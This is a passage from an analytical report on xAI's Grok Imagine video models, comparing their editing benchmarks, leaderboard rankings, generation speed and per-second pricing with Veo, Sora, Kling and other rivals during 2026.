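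The retailer should therefore check each clip before using it in the next request, especially when making several versions from one clip. In one of xAI's sample programs, a developer adds a party hat to a person in a video, then uses the result to make two more videos, one with sunglasses and one with a scarf. If the hat is crooked in the first video, it will probably be crooked in the other two.

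The retailer could also edit an eight-second clip first and extend it afterwards. The finished advertisement could then last 18 seconds, and the extension would start from a frame that already has the red kettle. Recolouring the photo before generating any video would be better still, because the retailer would avoid video editing and its 8.7-second limit, and could make a 15-second clip and extend it to 25 seconds.

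### xAI's comparison with Kling and Runway

xAI's launch announcement called the January model "a breakthrough video editing model" and supported this with a test against two competitors, Kling O1 and Runway's Aleph. Human raters compared edited videos side by side. Both videos came from the same source footage and the same instruction, and all comparisons were at 1280 by 720 pixels.

| | Grok Imagine | Kling O1 | Grok Imagine | Runway Aleph |
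|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 57% | 43% | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| Instruction following | 53.1% | 46.9% | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| Consistency | 60.6% | 39.4% | 63.1% | 36.9% |

Grok won every comparison. Its lead was largest against Aleph and smallest against Kling O1 on instruction following, where the raters were nearly evenly split. Each model had one output per instruction, so the raters weren't judging the best of several attempts.

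The source videos and instructions came from IVEBench, which Chen and colleagues had published three months earlier. It contains 600 videos, mostly from stock-footage libraries, each with one editing instruction. A language model wrote the instructions and people revised them. The edits fall into eight categories with 35 subcategories, from replacing a subject or changing the style to altering the camera angle. Chen and colleagues considered this range broader than that of earlier benchmarks, which consisted mostly of edits that also make sense for a still image.

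IVEBench also has its own automated scoring system, which xAI didn't use. It measures each edited video in 12 ways and combines the results into scores for picture quality, how well the video follows the instruction, and how well it preserves the parts that should stay the same. None of the eight research models scored above 0.7 out of 1 overall, or above 0.5 for following instructions. xAI's percentages are shares of human preferences, so they can't be compared with these scores.

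Using human raters is reasonable because people will watch the videos, but xAI left out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. It didn't say how many raters took part, who they were, or how many comparisons they made. It also didn't give margins of error or define "consistency", which could mean that a person looks the same throughout the clip or that the background matches the source.

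Chen and colleagues, by contrast, reported these details when they checked their software against human opinion. They trained 30 raters with written guidelines and examples, used 30 source videos and three models, and measured how well the raters agreed. A rater who couldn't choose could mark a pair as hard to distinguish, and each model then got half a point. Each pair of xAI's percentages adds up to 100, so xAI must have split ties, discarded them or not allowed them. Discarding ties would make a small lead look bigger.

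By the usual 95% standard, it takes about 50 independent votes to distinguish 64.1% from an even split, about 200 for 57%, and about 1,000 for 53.1%. If xAI collected one vote for each of the 600 instructions, Grok's lead over Kling O1 on instruction following could easily be chance, but its overall leads would still meet the standard.

xAI probably couldn't use all 600 videos as they were, however. The longest has 1,024 frames, which lasts 43 seconds at 24 frames a second and 17 seconds even at 60. Grok's editor accepts 8.7 seconds. xAI must have either shortened the longest videos or left them out, and its footnote mentions only "varying video lengths". The 400 videos in IVEBench's short set have at most 128 frames, so they would have fitted at ordinary frame rates.

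Grok's overall score against Aleph, 64.1%, is higher than its scores on the two individual criteria, 57.4% and 63.1%, so it can't be their average. xAI hasn't said how it arrived at the figure, but it may have asked raters separately which video they preferred. Grok's overall share could then exceed both scores if raters usually favoured it when it won on one criterion and lost on the other. Raters may also have considered picture quality, for which xAI published no separate score.

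### Independent rankings and the Video Edit Arena

Votes collected by other organisations are more useful here because xAI chose the competitors and method for its own test. On Design Arena, a voting site unrelated to Arena, a 480p version of Grok Imagine placed third for video editing with a score of 1253, three points behind second place. It had the highest win rate, 66%, Aigazine reported. A model can win most often and still rank third if it faced weaker opponents. Aigazine reported in another article that Grok later rose to first with 1281, ahead of Aleph and Kling O1, which agrees with the order in xAI's test.

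In March 2026 Arena opened its Video Edit Arena, which ranks editing models by blind votes. Grok placed first and Kling o3 Pro second, according to *2026's Top 2 AI Video Models Revealed*, a blog post by VO3 AI, which sells a competing video tool. The post gives no scores, so the size of Grok's lead is unclear. The result is still good evidence for xAI's claim, because xAI didn't run the vote and hadn't picked Kling o3 Pro for its own test.

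Grok's first place may not have lasted. In August, Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 led a video editing leaderboard with a score of 1,189 (±7) from 5,225 votes. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to AI models, described it as a "with-audio" leaderboard. On 1 December, Arena (2026) listed only one Video Edit board, with no separate audio version, so the August figures may come from a different organisation. Even so, they show that Grok was no longer first on every editing leaderboard.

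The March result is weak evidence about how Grok's editor compares in December, because Kling is now on version 4.0 while developers who edit through xAI's API still use grok-imagine-video. On Arena's text-to-video board, which tests a different skill, the January model was about 200 points behind the leader by 1 December.

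## How viewers ranked Grok Imagine against Veo and Sora

When the API launched, Grok Imagine ranked first for text-to-video on Artificial Analysis and fourth on Arena. xAI based its claim about quality on these two rankings, which both use blind votes. Grok Imagine also narrowly led Arena's image-to-video ranking. The top models on Arena had such similar scores that their order meant little. ByteDance, Alibaba and Google released much stronger models over the following months, and xAI's version 1.5 only partly caught up.

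### How votes become scores

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, or uploads a picture and describes what should happen, and then votes for one of two clips made by anonymous models. At first, voters had to use the chat service Discord. Arena, then called LMArena, later opened voting on its own website to attract a wider range of people, languages and prompts.

Arena's text-to-video board had 29 models in late January 2026, which makes 406 possible pairs. To turn votes on so many pairs into one list, ranking sites use a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each contestant a single number for its strength. If one model's score is *d* points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is:

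`1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))`

| Gap in points | Expected share for the higher-scoring model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 13 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Software looks for the scores that make the votes cast as likely as possible. If there are only two models and one wins 640 of 1,000 votes, its score is 100 points higher. With more models, the scores can also be used to compare two that viewers never judged against each other. If viewers prefer A to B 64% of the time and B to C 64% of the time, A's score is 200 points above C's, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C.

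People often call these numbers Elo scores, after the chess rating system that uses the same formula. A chess rating changes after each game, whereas Artificial Analysis fits all its votes at once, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) mentions a Bradley-Terry fit for several of its leaderboards but doesn't name the video ones.

Only the gaps between scores are meaningful. Adding 500 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so each site picks its own starting point. A score of 1357 on Arena therefore can't be compared with one of 1233 on Artificial Analysis, even for the same model.

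A single number per model also can't capture circular preferences. Suppose 60% of viewers prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The fit would give all three the same score and wrongly predict an even split in every pairing. This could happen with video if, for example, one model has the best motion, another the best sound and a third the best faces.

#### Margins of error and rank ranges

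Each score comes with a confidence interval, usually written as a margin such as ±12, which Arena estimates by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with some votes repeated and others left out, and fits the scores again. The spread of the results shows how much a score depends on which votes happened to come in. A 95% interval, the usual standard, covers the middle 95% of those results.

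More votes narrow the interval, but they can't correct for an unusual audience or a limited set of prompts. Artificial Analysis warns that even its statistical margins may be slightly too small, because the calculation treats every vote as independent. Several votes from one person reflect the same tastes, so they carry less information than the same number of votes from different people.

Arena also publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. The ranges in its January table match a count of overlapping intervals. A model's best possible rank is one place below the models whose entire intervals are above its own. Its worst possible rank is the rank it would have if every model with an overlapping interval were really better. A range of 1 to 7 means that the votes don't rule out first place or seventh.

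### The results at launch

In the Artificial Analysis table that xAI published, Grok Imagine ranked 1st, Veo 3.1 Fast 4th, Veo 3 5th, Sora 2 Pro 9th and Sora 2 12th. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* adds that Grok also ranked first for image-to-video, and that the models ranked below it included Runway Gen-4.5 and Kling 2.5 Turbo. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the founder of its publisher DeepLearning.AI, has personally invested in Artificial Analysis.

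Ranks alone can make small differences look large. On a later Artificial Analysis board, only 27 points separated 3rd place from 13th, which means the 3rd-placed model would win 54% of votes against the 13th under the formula. The eight places between Grok and Sora 2 Pro might have reflected either a clear preference among viewers or a slight one.

Arena's result is easier to judge because Arena published scores and margins. Its text-to-video table of 27 January listed only company names, so the model names below come from OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), which listed the same entries in February.

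| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Veo 3.1, with sound | 1370 ±14 | 12,508 | 1–5 |
| 2 | Sora 2 Pro | 1370 ±11 | 10,814 | 1–5 |
| 3 | Veo 3.1 Fast, with sound | 1366 ±13 | 13,148 | 1–5 |
| 4 | Grok Imagine Video, 720p | 1357 ±12 | 7,147 | 1–7 |
| 5 | Veo 3 Fast, with sound | 1350 ±11 | 25,770 | 1–7 |
| 6 | Veo 3, with sound | 1340 ±12 | 19,328 | 4–7 |
| 7 | Sora 2 | 1339 ±10 | 13,436 | 4–7 |

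Grok was 13 points behind the two leaders, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro. By the formula, either would win about 52 of every 100 votes against Grok, which is close to a tie. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gap between Grok and Veo 3.1 could plausibly have been anything from 5 points in Grok's favour to 31 against. The model in eighth place had 1266 points, well behind these seven. The result fits xAI's claim to match the top providers much better than its claim to lead them.

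Grok Imagine already had more than 7,000 votes on LMArena the day before the API opened, though it wasn't in the top ten of the site's table six days earlier. xAI may have collected those votes by testing the model under a codename, which LMArena allows before release.

Scores also moved during January by more than the 13-point gap between Grok and the leaders. OpenAI's best entry rose 29 points in about two weeks, from 1341 on 12 January to 1356 on 21 January and 1370 on 27 January. LMArena had told users to expect some movement as people on the web joined those on Discord, and chance may also account for part of the rise. A 13-point gap on one day is therefore weak evidence about which model viewers would prefer a month later.

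The Arena scores now on xAI's page date from 4 February, but earlier scores were probably similar. DeepLearning.AI's article lists Grok at 1362 points, Veo 3.1 at 1371 and Sora 2 Pro at 1369, and also ranks Grok fourth.

#### Starting from a picture

Grok did better on Arena's image-to-video board. DeepLearning.AI reported 1400 points for Grok and 1395 for Veo 3.1. On 10 February, Arena (2026) ranked Grok first with 1402 ±9 and the 1080p version of Veo 3.1 second with 1401 ±12. Grok was still first on 6 March, when Arena (2026) listed it at 1404 ±6, two points ahead of Google.

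A one-point lead corresponds to 50.14% of votes. Distinguishing that from an even split would take more than 450,000 direct votes between the two models, and Grok had 13,668 votes in total on 10 February. xAI could accurately say that Grok was at the top of the table for at least a month, but viewers had not shown a preference for it over Veo.

### Why the two rankings disagreed

In rankings taken within a day of each other, Sora 2 Pro tied for the highest text-to-video score on Arena but placed ninth on Artificial Analysis. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The two sites showed people different things, and the most important difference was probably sound.

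#### Sound

Arena ranks clips with sound and silent clips on the same leaderboard. Google's Veo 3 appeared both with and without sound, which gives a fairly direct estimate of how much voters valued sound. OpenEnvision Lab listed Veo 3 at 1340 with sound and 1256 without, an 84-point gap that implies the version with sound would win 62% of votes between the two. For Veo 3 Fast, the gap was 99 points, which implies 64%.

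CodeSOTA's *AI Video Generation Arena* (2026) gave a larger figure, 124 points, but it compared Veo 3.1 with sound to the older Veo 3 without sound, so part of that gap must come from the newer model. CodeSOTA also described Sora 2 as lacking sound, although Artificial Analysis lists it among models that generate audio.

Artificial Analysis now ranks silent clips and clips with sound on separate boards and never compares the two. xAI didn't say which kind of ranking it quoted in January. It most likely covered silent clips, because it included Kling 2.5 Turbo, which DeepLearning.AI describes as a model without audio. Artificial Analysis could have run one mixed board at the time, as Arena did, but silent models would then have struggled to rank highly if its voters cared about sound as much as Arena's.

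If the January leaderboard compared videos without sound, Grok ranked first on visuals alone. The result would then not support xAI's promotion of "native video-audio generation", and it would not reflect the quality of Veo's or Sora's sound either. This would help explain why Sora 2 Pro ranked so much lower there than on Arena.

Later results follow the same pattern. Around May or June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranked the January Grok model 11th, while the same page ranked it 4th among silent clips. The two boards had different competitors, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable, but Grok seems to have gained less from its soundtrack than several rivals did from theirs.

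#### Voters

Anyone with an account can generate clips and vote on Arena. Artificial Analysis currently counts only votes from private evaluators it has screened in advance. About one in five comparisons in a text-to-video session is a test with an agreed answer, and the firm discards every vote from a session that fails. Evaluators must play each clip for at least eight seconds before voting. On the audio board, the firm asks them to use headphones and adjusts the volume so that no model wins by being louder.

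This rule may not have applied to the ranking xAI quoted. *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' image-to-video ranking from autumn 2026, includes public votes from before 1 January 2026 in its silent ratings, which suggests a change just before Grok arrived. But the firm's tables from around May and August still described their basis as "blind user votes", so it may have introduced the rule later and backdated the cut-off to 1 January.

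If the cut-off was already in force, all of Grok's votes came from screened evaluators, while older competitors also had votes from unscreened ones. The two groups might have had different tastes. Artificial Analysis hasn't published figures that would show whether this helped Grok.

#### Prompts and resolution

Arena's voters write their own prompts, so its ranking reflects what they choose to make. Artificial Analysis writes its prompts in advance. Its current text-to-video test has 1,000 prompts with sound and 500 without, spread evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and animation, and ten skills, such as physics and camera control. The firm replaces its prompts regularly, so the January ones may have been different. It makes them difficult because leading models all handle simple requests well. A model that excels at short, casual prompts could therefore do better on Arena.

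Resolution made a smaller difference than sound. On Arena's February image-to-video board, Grok scored 1402 at 720p and 1380 at 480p, a gap equivalent to the sharper version winning 53% of votes between the two. Using 1080p raised Veo 3.1's score by 22 points in text-to-video and six in image-to-video, but lowered Veo 3.1 Fast's image-to-video score by one point. Artificial Analysis now shows clips at up to 1080p and doesn't enlarge smaller ones, so the January model's 720p clips would be at a slight disadvantage.

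### How the scores changed after launch

On Arena's text-to-video board, the January model fell from fourth place to eighth by May while its score hardly moved.

| Date in 2026 | January model's rank | Its score | Leader | Leader's expected share against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 4th | 1357 ±12 | Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro, 1370 | 52% |
| 6 March | 6th | 1358 ±9 | Veo 3.1 at 1080p, 1381 | 53% |
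| 12 May | 8th | 1357 ±7 | Seedance 2.0, 1457 | 64% |
| 1 December | Below 15th | 1340 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 1541 | 76% |

Grok dropped to sixth in March after Google entered 1080p versions of Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast. The score gaps were still small then, but by 12 May, Seedance 2.0, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, was 100 points ahead of Grok, and a model from Alibaba was 78 ahead. Grok's position was well established by then because it had 108,058 votes, far more than any other model on the board.

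But Grok had lost very little ground to its original competitors. In May, the best Veo model was 15 points above it and Sora 2 Pro was 11 points above it. All three companies had fallen behind the same two newcomers.

Artificial Analysis recorded a similar change. In its table from around May or June, Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 led the silent text-to-video board with 1357 points to Grok's 1233, a gap that means HappyHorse would be expected to win about 67% of votes between the two. With sound, HappyHorse and Seedance 2.0 both had 1211. Grok had 1078, still roughly level with the models xAI had named in January, Veo 3.1 (1094) and Sora 2 Pro (1072).

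#### Version 1.5

xAI's new model, version 1.5, was first on Arena's image-to-video board in June. In August it was fourth, with 1111 points, in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 led with 1191. This was a test of animating pictures and shouldn't be mistaken for a text-to-video result.

In August, version 1.5 led the January model by 35 points with sound, enough to win 55% of votes between the two. Without sound, it led by a negligible three points. Viewers may therefore have preferred the new model mostly for its audio, although xAI had also advertised better motion and physics.

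By autumn, version 1.5 had dropped to ninth on that board, with 1067 points. Artificial Analysis had changed the model it uses as its fixed reference point, so the lower score doesn't mean version 1.5 got worse. Its lead over Kling 3.0 Pro grew from 39 points in August to 67 in autumn, and its gap to the leader shrank from 80 points to 73.

Most of the drop in rank came from new competitors. Artificial Analysis dates version 1.5 to May and seven of the eight models above it to July or later, including two FLUX models, Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0. By November, buyers had much stronger alternatives than in August, when Grok ranked fourth.

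#### The December tables

On 1 December, Arena ranked version 1.5 fifth for text-to-video with 1487 points, tied with Seedance 2.5. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led with 1541 and, based on the scores, should win 58% of votes against Grok. The two launch rivals ranked much lower. Sora 2 Pro, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then, was 14th with 1368, and Veo 3.1 was 15th with 1364. Version 1.5 should win about two-thirds of votes against either.

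xAI had therefore opened a clear lead over the best Veo and Sora models from its January comparison, but with a different model and after Google had moved on. Google held the top three places with its Gemini Omni models, and Kling 4.0 was fourth.

It is unclear which system earned the text-to-video score. Arena added it on 5 September as "grok-imagine-video-1.5-agent", but the December table omits "agent", and Arena hasn't explained why. An agent might rewrite the prompt or plan the scene before generating the video. If so, a developer who requests grok-imagine-video-1.5 through the API may not get the full system that Arena's voters judged.

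Version 1.5 did less well at animating a supplied picture than at generating video from text, the reverse of Grok's results at launch. On the same day, Arena (2026) ranked it 11th for image-to-video with 1453 points, behind Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash with 1510. The January model was 15th with 1410.

### What viewers' votes leave out

Voters compare only finished clips, not requests that timed out or that moderation blocked, so a service can fail often and still have an excellent score. Artificial Analysis acknowledges a related problem on its editing leaderboard, where some models refuse footage of real people or copyrighted material. It scores those models only on the requests they complete and adds a note.

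The score also doesn't show how much the quality of a model's output varies. If one model's clips were always acceptable and another's were superb half the time and unusable the other half, viewers might split their votes evenly between them. A retailer making five hundred clips overnight would want the first model, while a film-maker who can discard bad attempts might prefer the second.

Long scenes also get little attention. Artificial Analysis uses ten-second clips, or shorter ones if a model can't make clips that long. Its prompts include shot changes and short stories, but a ten-second clip can't show whether an actor's face stays the same through a 25-second extended video or across a series of advertisements.

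Viewers can also prefer a clip that is wrong. Most people wouldn't notice blood flowing the wrong way through the valves in an animation of a beating heart if the lighting and movement looked convincing. Artificial Analysis gives its evaluators hints about what to look for, such as physics or readable text, but spotting this mistake takes knowledge of anatomy, so a school or medical company would have to have an expert check the clip.

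An overall score averages results across very different kinds of video. A model could win 70% of votes against a rival on product shots but only 30% on people talking, and the two could still have equal scores. Artificial Analysis says the best model for a brand film may not be the best for demonstrating an app, and it publishes separate rankings by use and skill. Version 1.5 performed unevenly across kinds of prompt in OpenRouter's small tests.

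A developer choosing between models can learn more from a blind comparison using the prompts the product will use. Twenty or thirty prompts may be enough to reveal a serious weakness, but detecting a difference as small as the one between Grok and Arena's leaders in January would take about 2,700 direct votes. For most buyers, a difference that small matters less than the price of each clip or how long it takes to arrive.

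## Speed and price per clip

xAI claimed on X that Grok Imagine was the world's fastest video API, but in independent timings around launch it was slower than at least two rivals, though about four times as fast as Sora 2 Pro. xAI's claim about cost is better supported. In January, Grok cost less per second than any of the Google and OpenAI models xAI compared it with, and Google undercut it about two months later.

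### xAI's speed test

According to its launch announcement, xAI measured latency by running 10 prompts 10 times each on every model, which produced 100 eight-second clips per model at 720p. A program started a timer with each request and checked once a second whether the clip was ready, so a reading could be up to a second too long. xAI then plotted each model's median (P50) latency against its quality score.

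The same request takes longer when the servers are busy, so running each prompt 10 times evens out some of the variation. Repetition helps less if all the runs happen on one quiet afternoon, and xAI didn't say when it ran them. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest jobs took. A model that usually takes 30 seconds but sometimes takes five minutes can have the same median as one that always takes 30 seconds.

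xAI reached Grok through its own API, Sora through OpenAI's, and Veo through Vertex, Google's cloud service for developers. It reached every other model through fal.ai, a company that offers many developers' models through one API. Any delay that fal added would have counted against those models but not against Grok. The comparisons with Sora and Veo don't have this problem.

The announcement's table compares Grok with only four models, all from Google and OpenAI, so beating them would not make Grok the fastest in the world. In November, xAI's product page still showed the table with its January date, although OpenAI had shut down the Sora models and their API on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2*.

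### Slower than Vidu and Kling

*xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reported average generation times from Artificial Analysis that include companies missing from xAI's table.

| Model | Average time per video |
|---|---|
| Vidu Q2 | 39.1 seconds |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 89.2 seconds |
| Grok Imagine | 110.1 seconds |
| MiniMax Hailuo 2.3 | 167.1 seconds |
| Sora 2 Pro | 448.4 seconds |

Vidu was nearly three times as fast as Grok. Sora 2 Pro came last, and OpenAI's model page, *Sora 2 Pro*, also rates its speed as "Slowest". The list doesn't include a generation time for Veo, so it doesn't show whether Grok was faster than Google's models.

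These times and xAI's launch claim could both be accurate if xAI meant only the models in its table. There are other possible reasons for a difference, but clip length is a weak explanation. Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons* gives the time for a five-second 720p clip, or one at the closest settings the model offers. If the firm used the same settings in January, its clips were shorter than xAI's and should have taken less time.

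The type of average may matter more, because the article reports times "on average" while Artificial Analysis now publishes medians. If 110.1 seconds was a mean, a few very slow jobs could have raised it well above the typical wait.

Heavy traffic is another plausible cause. xAI had just opened the API, and its consumer product was making about 41 million clips a day, possibly on the same machines. xAI may have run its own test before outside developers started using the API.

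### Later timings

Grok's times were much shorter in later measurements.

| Source and date | Model | Clip | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Hour, April 2026 | January model | – | 23.1 seconds |
| xAI, June 2026 | Previous model in the apps | 6 seconds, 720p | More than 40 seconds |
| xAI, June 2026 | Video 1.5 Fast, in the apps | 6 seconds, 720p | About 25 seconds |
| OpenRouter, late 2026 | January model | Customers' own requests | 22.7 seconds (median) |
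| OpenRouter, late 2026 | Version 1.5 | Customers' own requests | 32.4 seconds (median) |

The April figure comes from Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026), which combines scores, speeds and prices from several ranking sites. It lists Seedance 2.0, the top model in its table, at 35 seconds. Grok may have been among the faster services by then, but ranking them by speed would require times for all the main models from the same week.

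OpenRouter also found that the January model produced 13.8 seconds of video per minute of waiting. At that speed, a 22.7-second wait produces about 5.2 seconds of video, so OpenRouter's customers were probably requesting clips of around five seconds. An eight-second clip would take about 35 seconds.

The June figure of about 25 seconds is for Video 1.5 Fast, the variant in the apps. xAI gave no time for the variant that developers use. It said that Fast "almost doubles generation speed", but cutting the time from 40 seconds to 25 increases speed by 60%.

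Developers who switched from the January model to version 1.5 may have had to wait longer. On OpenRouter, version 1.5's median wait was 43% longer. Part of the difference could come from customers asking version 1.5 for longer clips or for 1080p, which the January model can't produce.

Speed matters more when someone watches each clip before changing the prompt, because they have to wait for every attempt. Five attempts in a row would take about 37 minutes at Sora 2 Pro's average time, nine minutes at Grok's launch average, and just under two minutes at Grok's later median.

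A retailer ordering five hundred clips overnight can run many jobs at once, so the limit on requests matters more than the time each clip takes. xAI's page for the January model, *grok-imagine-video*, lists a limit of 70 requests a minute, enough to submit all five hundred in just over seven minutes. Version 1.5 accepts 10 requests a second. xAI sells faster processing for text at double the usual price, but not for video.

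### Paying by the second

xAI charges for each second of finished video, at a rate that depends on the model and resolution. The length of the written prompt doesn't affect the price. The January model's rate at 720p is $0.07 a second, or $4.20 a minute, with sound included. These are the rates in xAI's *Pricing*, dated 10 October 2026:

| Model | 480p | 720p | 1080p | Each input picture | Input video |
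|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-imagine-video | $0.05 | $0.07 | – | $0.002 | $0.01 per second |
| grok-imagine-video-1.5 | $0.08 | $0.14 | $0.25 | $0.01 | – |
| grok-imagine-video-1.5-lite | $0.02 | $0.03 | $0.14 | $0.01 | – |

The table also shows that the lite version was available by 10 October, a month earlier than the guide to video generation establishes.

Input pictures add little to the bill. Fourteen reference pictures, the maximum on version 1.5, cost $0.14, the same as one more second of 720p video. Preset voices are free, according to xAI's page for version 1.5. Silent clips cost the same as clips with sound, and the Batch API gives no discount on video.

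At 720p, version 1.5 costs twice as much as the January model. The higher price is harder to justify for animating pictures without sound, where Artificial Analysis rated the two models almost equally.

An eight-second clip from the lite version costs $0.24 at 720p and $1.12 at 1080p. The extra $0.88 pays only for enlarging the same video, which a developer who already has software for that could do for less. An eight-second clip from version 1.5 costs $1.12 at 720p and $2.00 at native 1080p.

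The kettle advertisement from earlier, which had three steps, shows how the charges add up:

1. **Generate.** Five seconds at 720p on version 1.5 cost $0.70, and the two reference pictures cost $0.02.
2. **Extend.** The January model takes five seconds of input video for $0.05 and adds three seconds for $0.21. This assumes that the standard rates apply to the new seconds only. xAI currently offers extension at a promotional rate, so the real charge may differ.
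3. **Edit.** Eight seconds of input cost $0.08 and eight seconds of output cost $0.56.

The total is $1.62, and the colour change accounts for 40% of it. Each retry of that edit costs another $0.64.

Developers can also buy Grok's output from other companies. fal charges $0.07 a second for the January model, the same as xAI, according to fal's *Grok Imagine vs Veo 3.1*. For version 1.5, the creative platform Krea charges 5% more than xAI, or $0.147 a second at 720p, according to its *Grok Imagine 1.5*. EmpirioLabs' *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 API* lists rates 20% above xAI's and a price for input pictures that is five times xAI's. A reseller may still suit a developer who wants one account for many models.

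### What Veo and Sora cost

Published price comparisons have been unreliable. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* lists Veo 3.1 with audio at $12 a minute, but Artificial Analysis lists it at $24. The higher figure matches Google's price page, which in March 2026 listed Veo 3.1 with sound at $0.40 a second, or $24 a minute, for 720p or 1080p video. Veo 3.1 Fast cost $0.15 a second, or $9 a minute.

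The $12 figure is almost certainly the price without sound. Pika, which resells Google's models, lists Veo 3.1 at $0.20 a second for silent video and $0.40 with audio. LLM Gateway's *Veo 3.1* gives the same range for Vertex. DeepLearning.AI therefore compared a silent Veo clip with a Grok clip that had sound, which roughly halved Grok's apparent price advantage.

The usual figure of $30 a minute for Sora 2 Pro exaggerates Grok's price advantage because it applies to video with about twice as many pixels as Grok's. OpenAI charged $0.30 a second at 720p, $0.50 at 1792 by 1024 pixels and $0.70 at 1080p, and the $30 figure matches the middle rate. An eight-second clip cost $0.56 on Grok. On Sora 2 Pro it cost $4.00 at the middle rate, about seven times as much, and $2.40 at 720p, a little over four times as much.

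Here is what an eight-second 720p clip with sound cost at each company's own rates:

| Model | Early 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, January model | $0.56 | $0.56 |
| Sora 2 | $0.80 | Withdrawn |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $1.20 | $0.80 |
| Sora 2 Pro | $2.40 | Withdrawn |
| Veo 3.1 | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | – | $0.40 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | – | About $0.81 |
| Grok, version 1.5 | – | $1.12 |
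| Grok, version 1.5 lite | – | $0.24 |

Sora 2 cost only 24 cents more per clip than Grok Imagine, and viewers on Arena rated the two almost equally.

Some models from smaller companies were cheaper than Grok even at launch. LTX-2 Fast, which came out in October 2025, cost $2.40 a minute with audio. But it scored 149 points lower than Grok on the Artificial Analysis board for video with sound, so Grok should win about 70% of votes against it. On that board in May or June, Grok was the cheapest of the top 11 models for which Artificial Analysis gave a price, which supports xAI's argument that Grok offered good quality for the money.

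Google responded in the spring with Veo 3.1 Lite, priced at $0.05 a second for 720p, and cut the price of Veo 3.1 Fast from 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half*. At 720p, Lite cost $3.00 a minute to Grok's $4.20, and it scored only three points lower with sound. Artificial Analysis listed Lite higher than Grok, at $4.80 a minute, because it uses 1080p prices where a model offers that resolution, and its Grok price was for 720p.

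By October Google also had a newer model, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, that cost less than version 1.5. Google charges for it by the token, a small unit of output. One second of 720p video uses 5,792 tokens, which at $17.50 per million comes to about $0.10. Version 1.5 costs 40% more. xAI's lite version has the lowest price in the table, but the cost per usable clip also depends on how many clips are good enough to keep.

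### The cost of a clip worth keeping

Customers also pay for the attempts they throw away, so the average cost of each clip they keep is:

`price per second × seconds ÷ share of clips kept`

If an advertiser keeps one eight-second clip in five, each usable clip costs $2.80 on the January model (five attempts at $0.56 each). If the advertiser kept the same share, Sora 2 Pro would have cost $12 per usable clip at 720p and $20 at the higher resolution, which was priced at $30 per minute.

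One clip in five is worth keeping on average, but an advertiser who makes ten still has an 11% chance of getting none, so the budget for one important shot should allow for more than five attempts.

A weaker model loses its price advantage when the difference in the share kept outweighs the difference in price. Two models cost the same per usable clip when:

`cheaper model's share ÷ dearer model's share = cheaper price ÷ dearer price`

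| Cheaper model | Dearer model | Share kept from the dearer model | Share at which the cheaper model loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, January model ($0.07) | Sora 2 Pro ($0.30) | 50% | Below 12% |
| Grok, January model ($0.07) | Sora 2 ($0.10) | 50% | Below 35% |
| Version 1.5 lite ($0.03) | Version 1.5 ($0.14) | 50% | Below 11% |
| Veo 3.1 Lite ($0.05) | Grok, January model ($0.07) | 50% | Below 36% |

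Grok had a large price advantage over Sora 2 Pro. If half of Sora 2 Pro's clips were usable, Grok would still have cost less per usable clip even if only one in eight of its own were. Its advantage over Sora 2 was much smaller, and a developer whose prompts suited Sora 2 could easily have saved money by paying the higher rate.

No one has published what share of their clips customers keep, and viewers' votes don't reveal it. The share depends on the job. A slow shot of a mountain might work on the first attempt, while a presenter holding a readable label might take twenty.

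The share of clips kept matters more when staff time is included. If someone earning $30 an hour spends a minute checking each clip, every attempt costs another $0.50. With one in five kept, a usable clip then costs $5.30 on Grok and $14.50 on Sora 2 Pro at 720p. Grok is still much cheaper at that rate. If half of Sora's clips were usable, 18% of Grok's would have to be usable to match Sora's cost per usable clip, compared with 12% before counting staff time. With the lite version, checking an eight-second clip would cost about twice as much as making it.

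Developers can also save money by doing more of the trial and error with still images. On version 1.5, five text-only attempts at an eight-second 720p clip cost $5.60. Five images from xAI's newer image model cost $0.20 in total at its lowest setting, and animating the best one costs $1.13, including the charge for the input image, which brings the total to $1.33. If the animation needs a second attempt, the total rises to $2.46, still less than half the price of five text-only attempts.

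### Paying for blocked clips

xAI charges for clips that its moderation blocks after making them. According to its price page, when its system finds that a request breaks the usage guidelines, "we will still charge for the generation of the request". An earlier copy of xAI's *Pricing* has the same rule. It has no exception for video, so an eight-second clip from the January model at 720p costs $0.56 even if the customer never sees it. The same applies if the system blocks a harmless clip by mistake.

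xAI also charges a $0.05 fee for violations that it catches before generation, but only in the Responses API, its interface for language models. The price page sets no such fee for video requests, and it doesn't mention video jobs that fail because of a fault at xAI.

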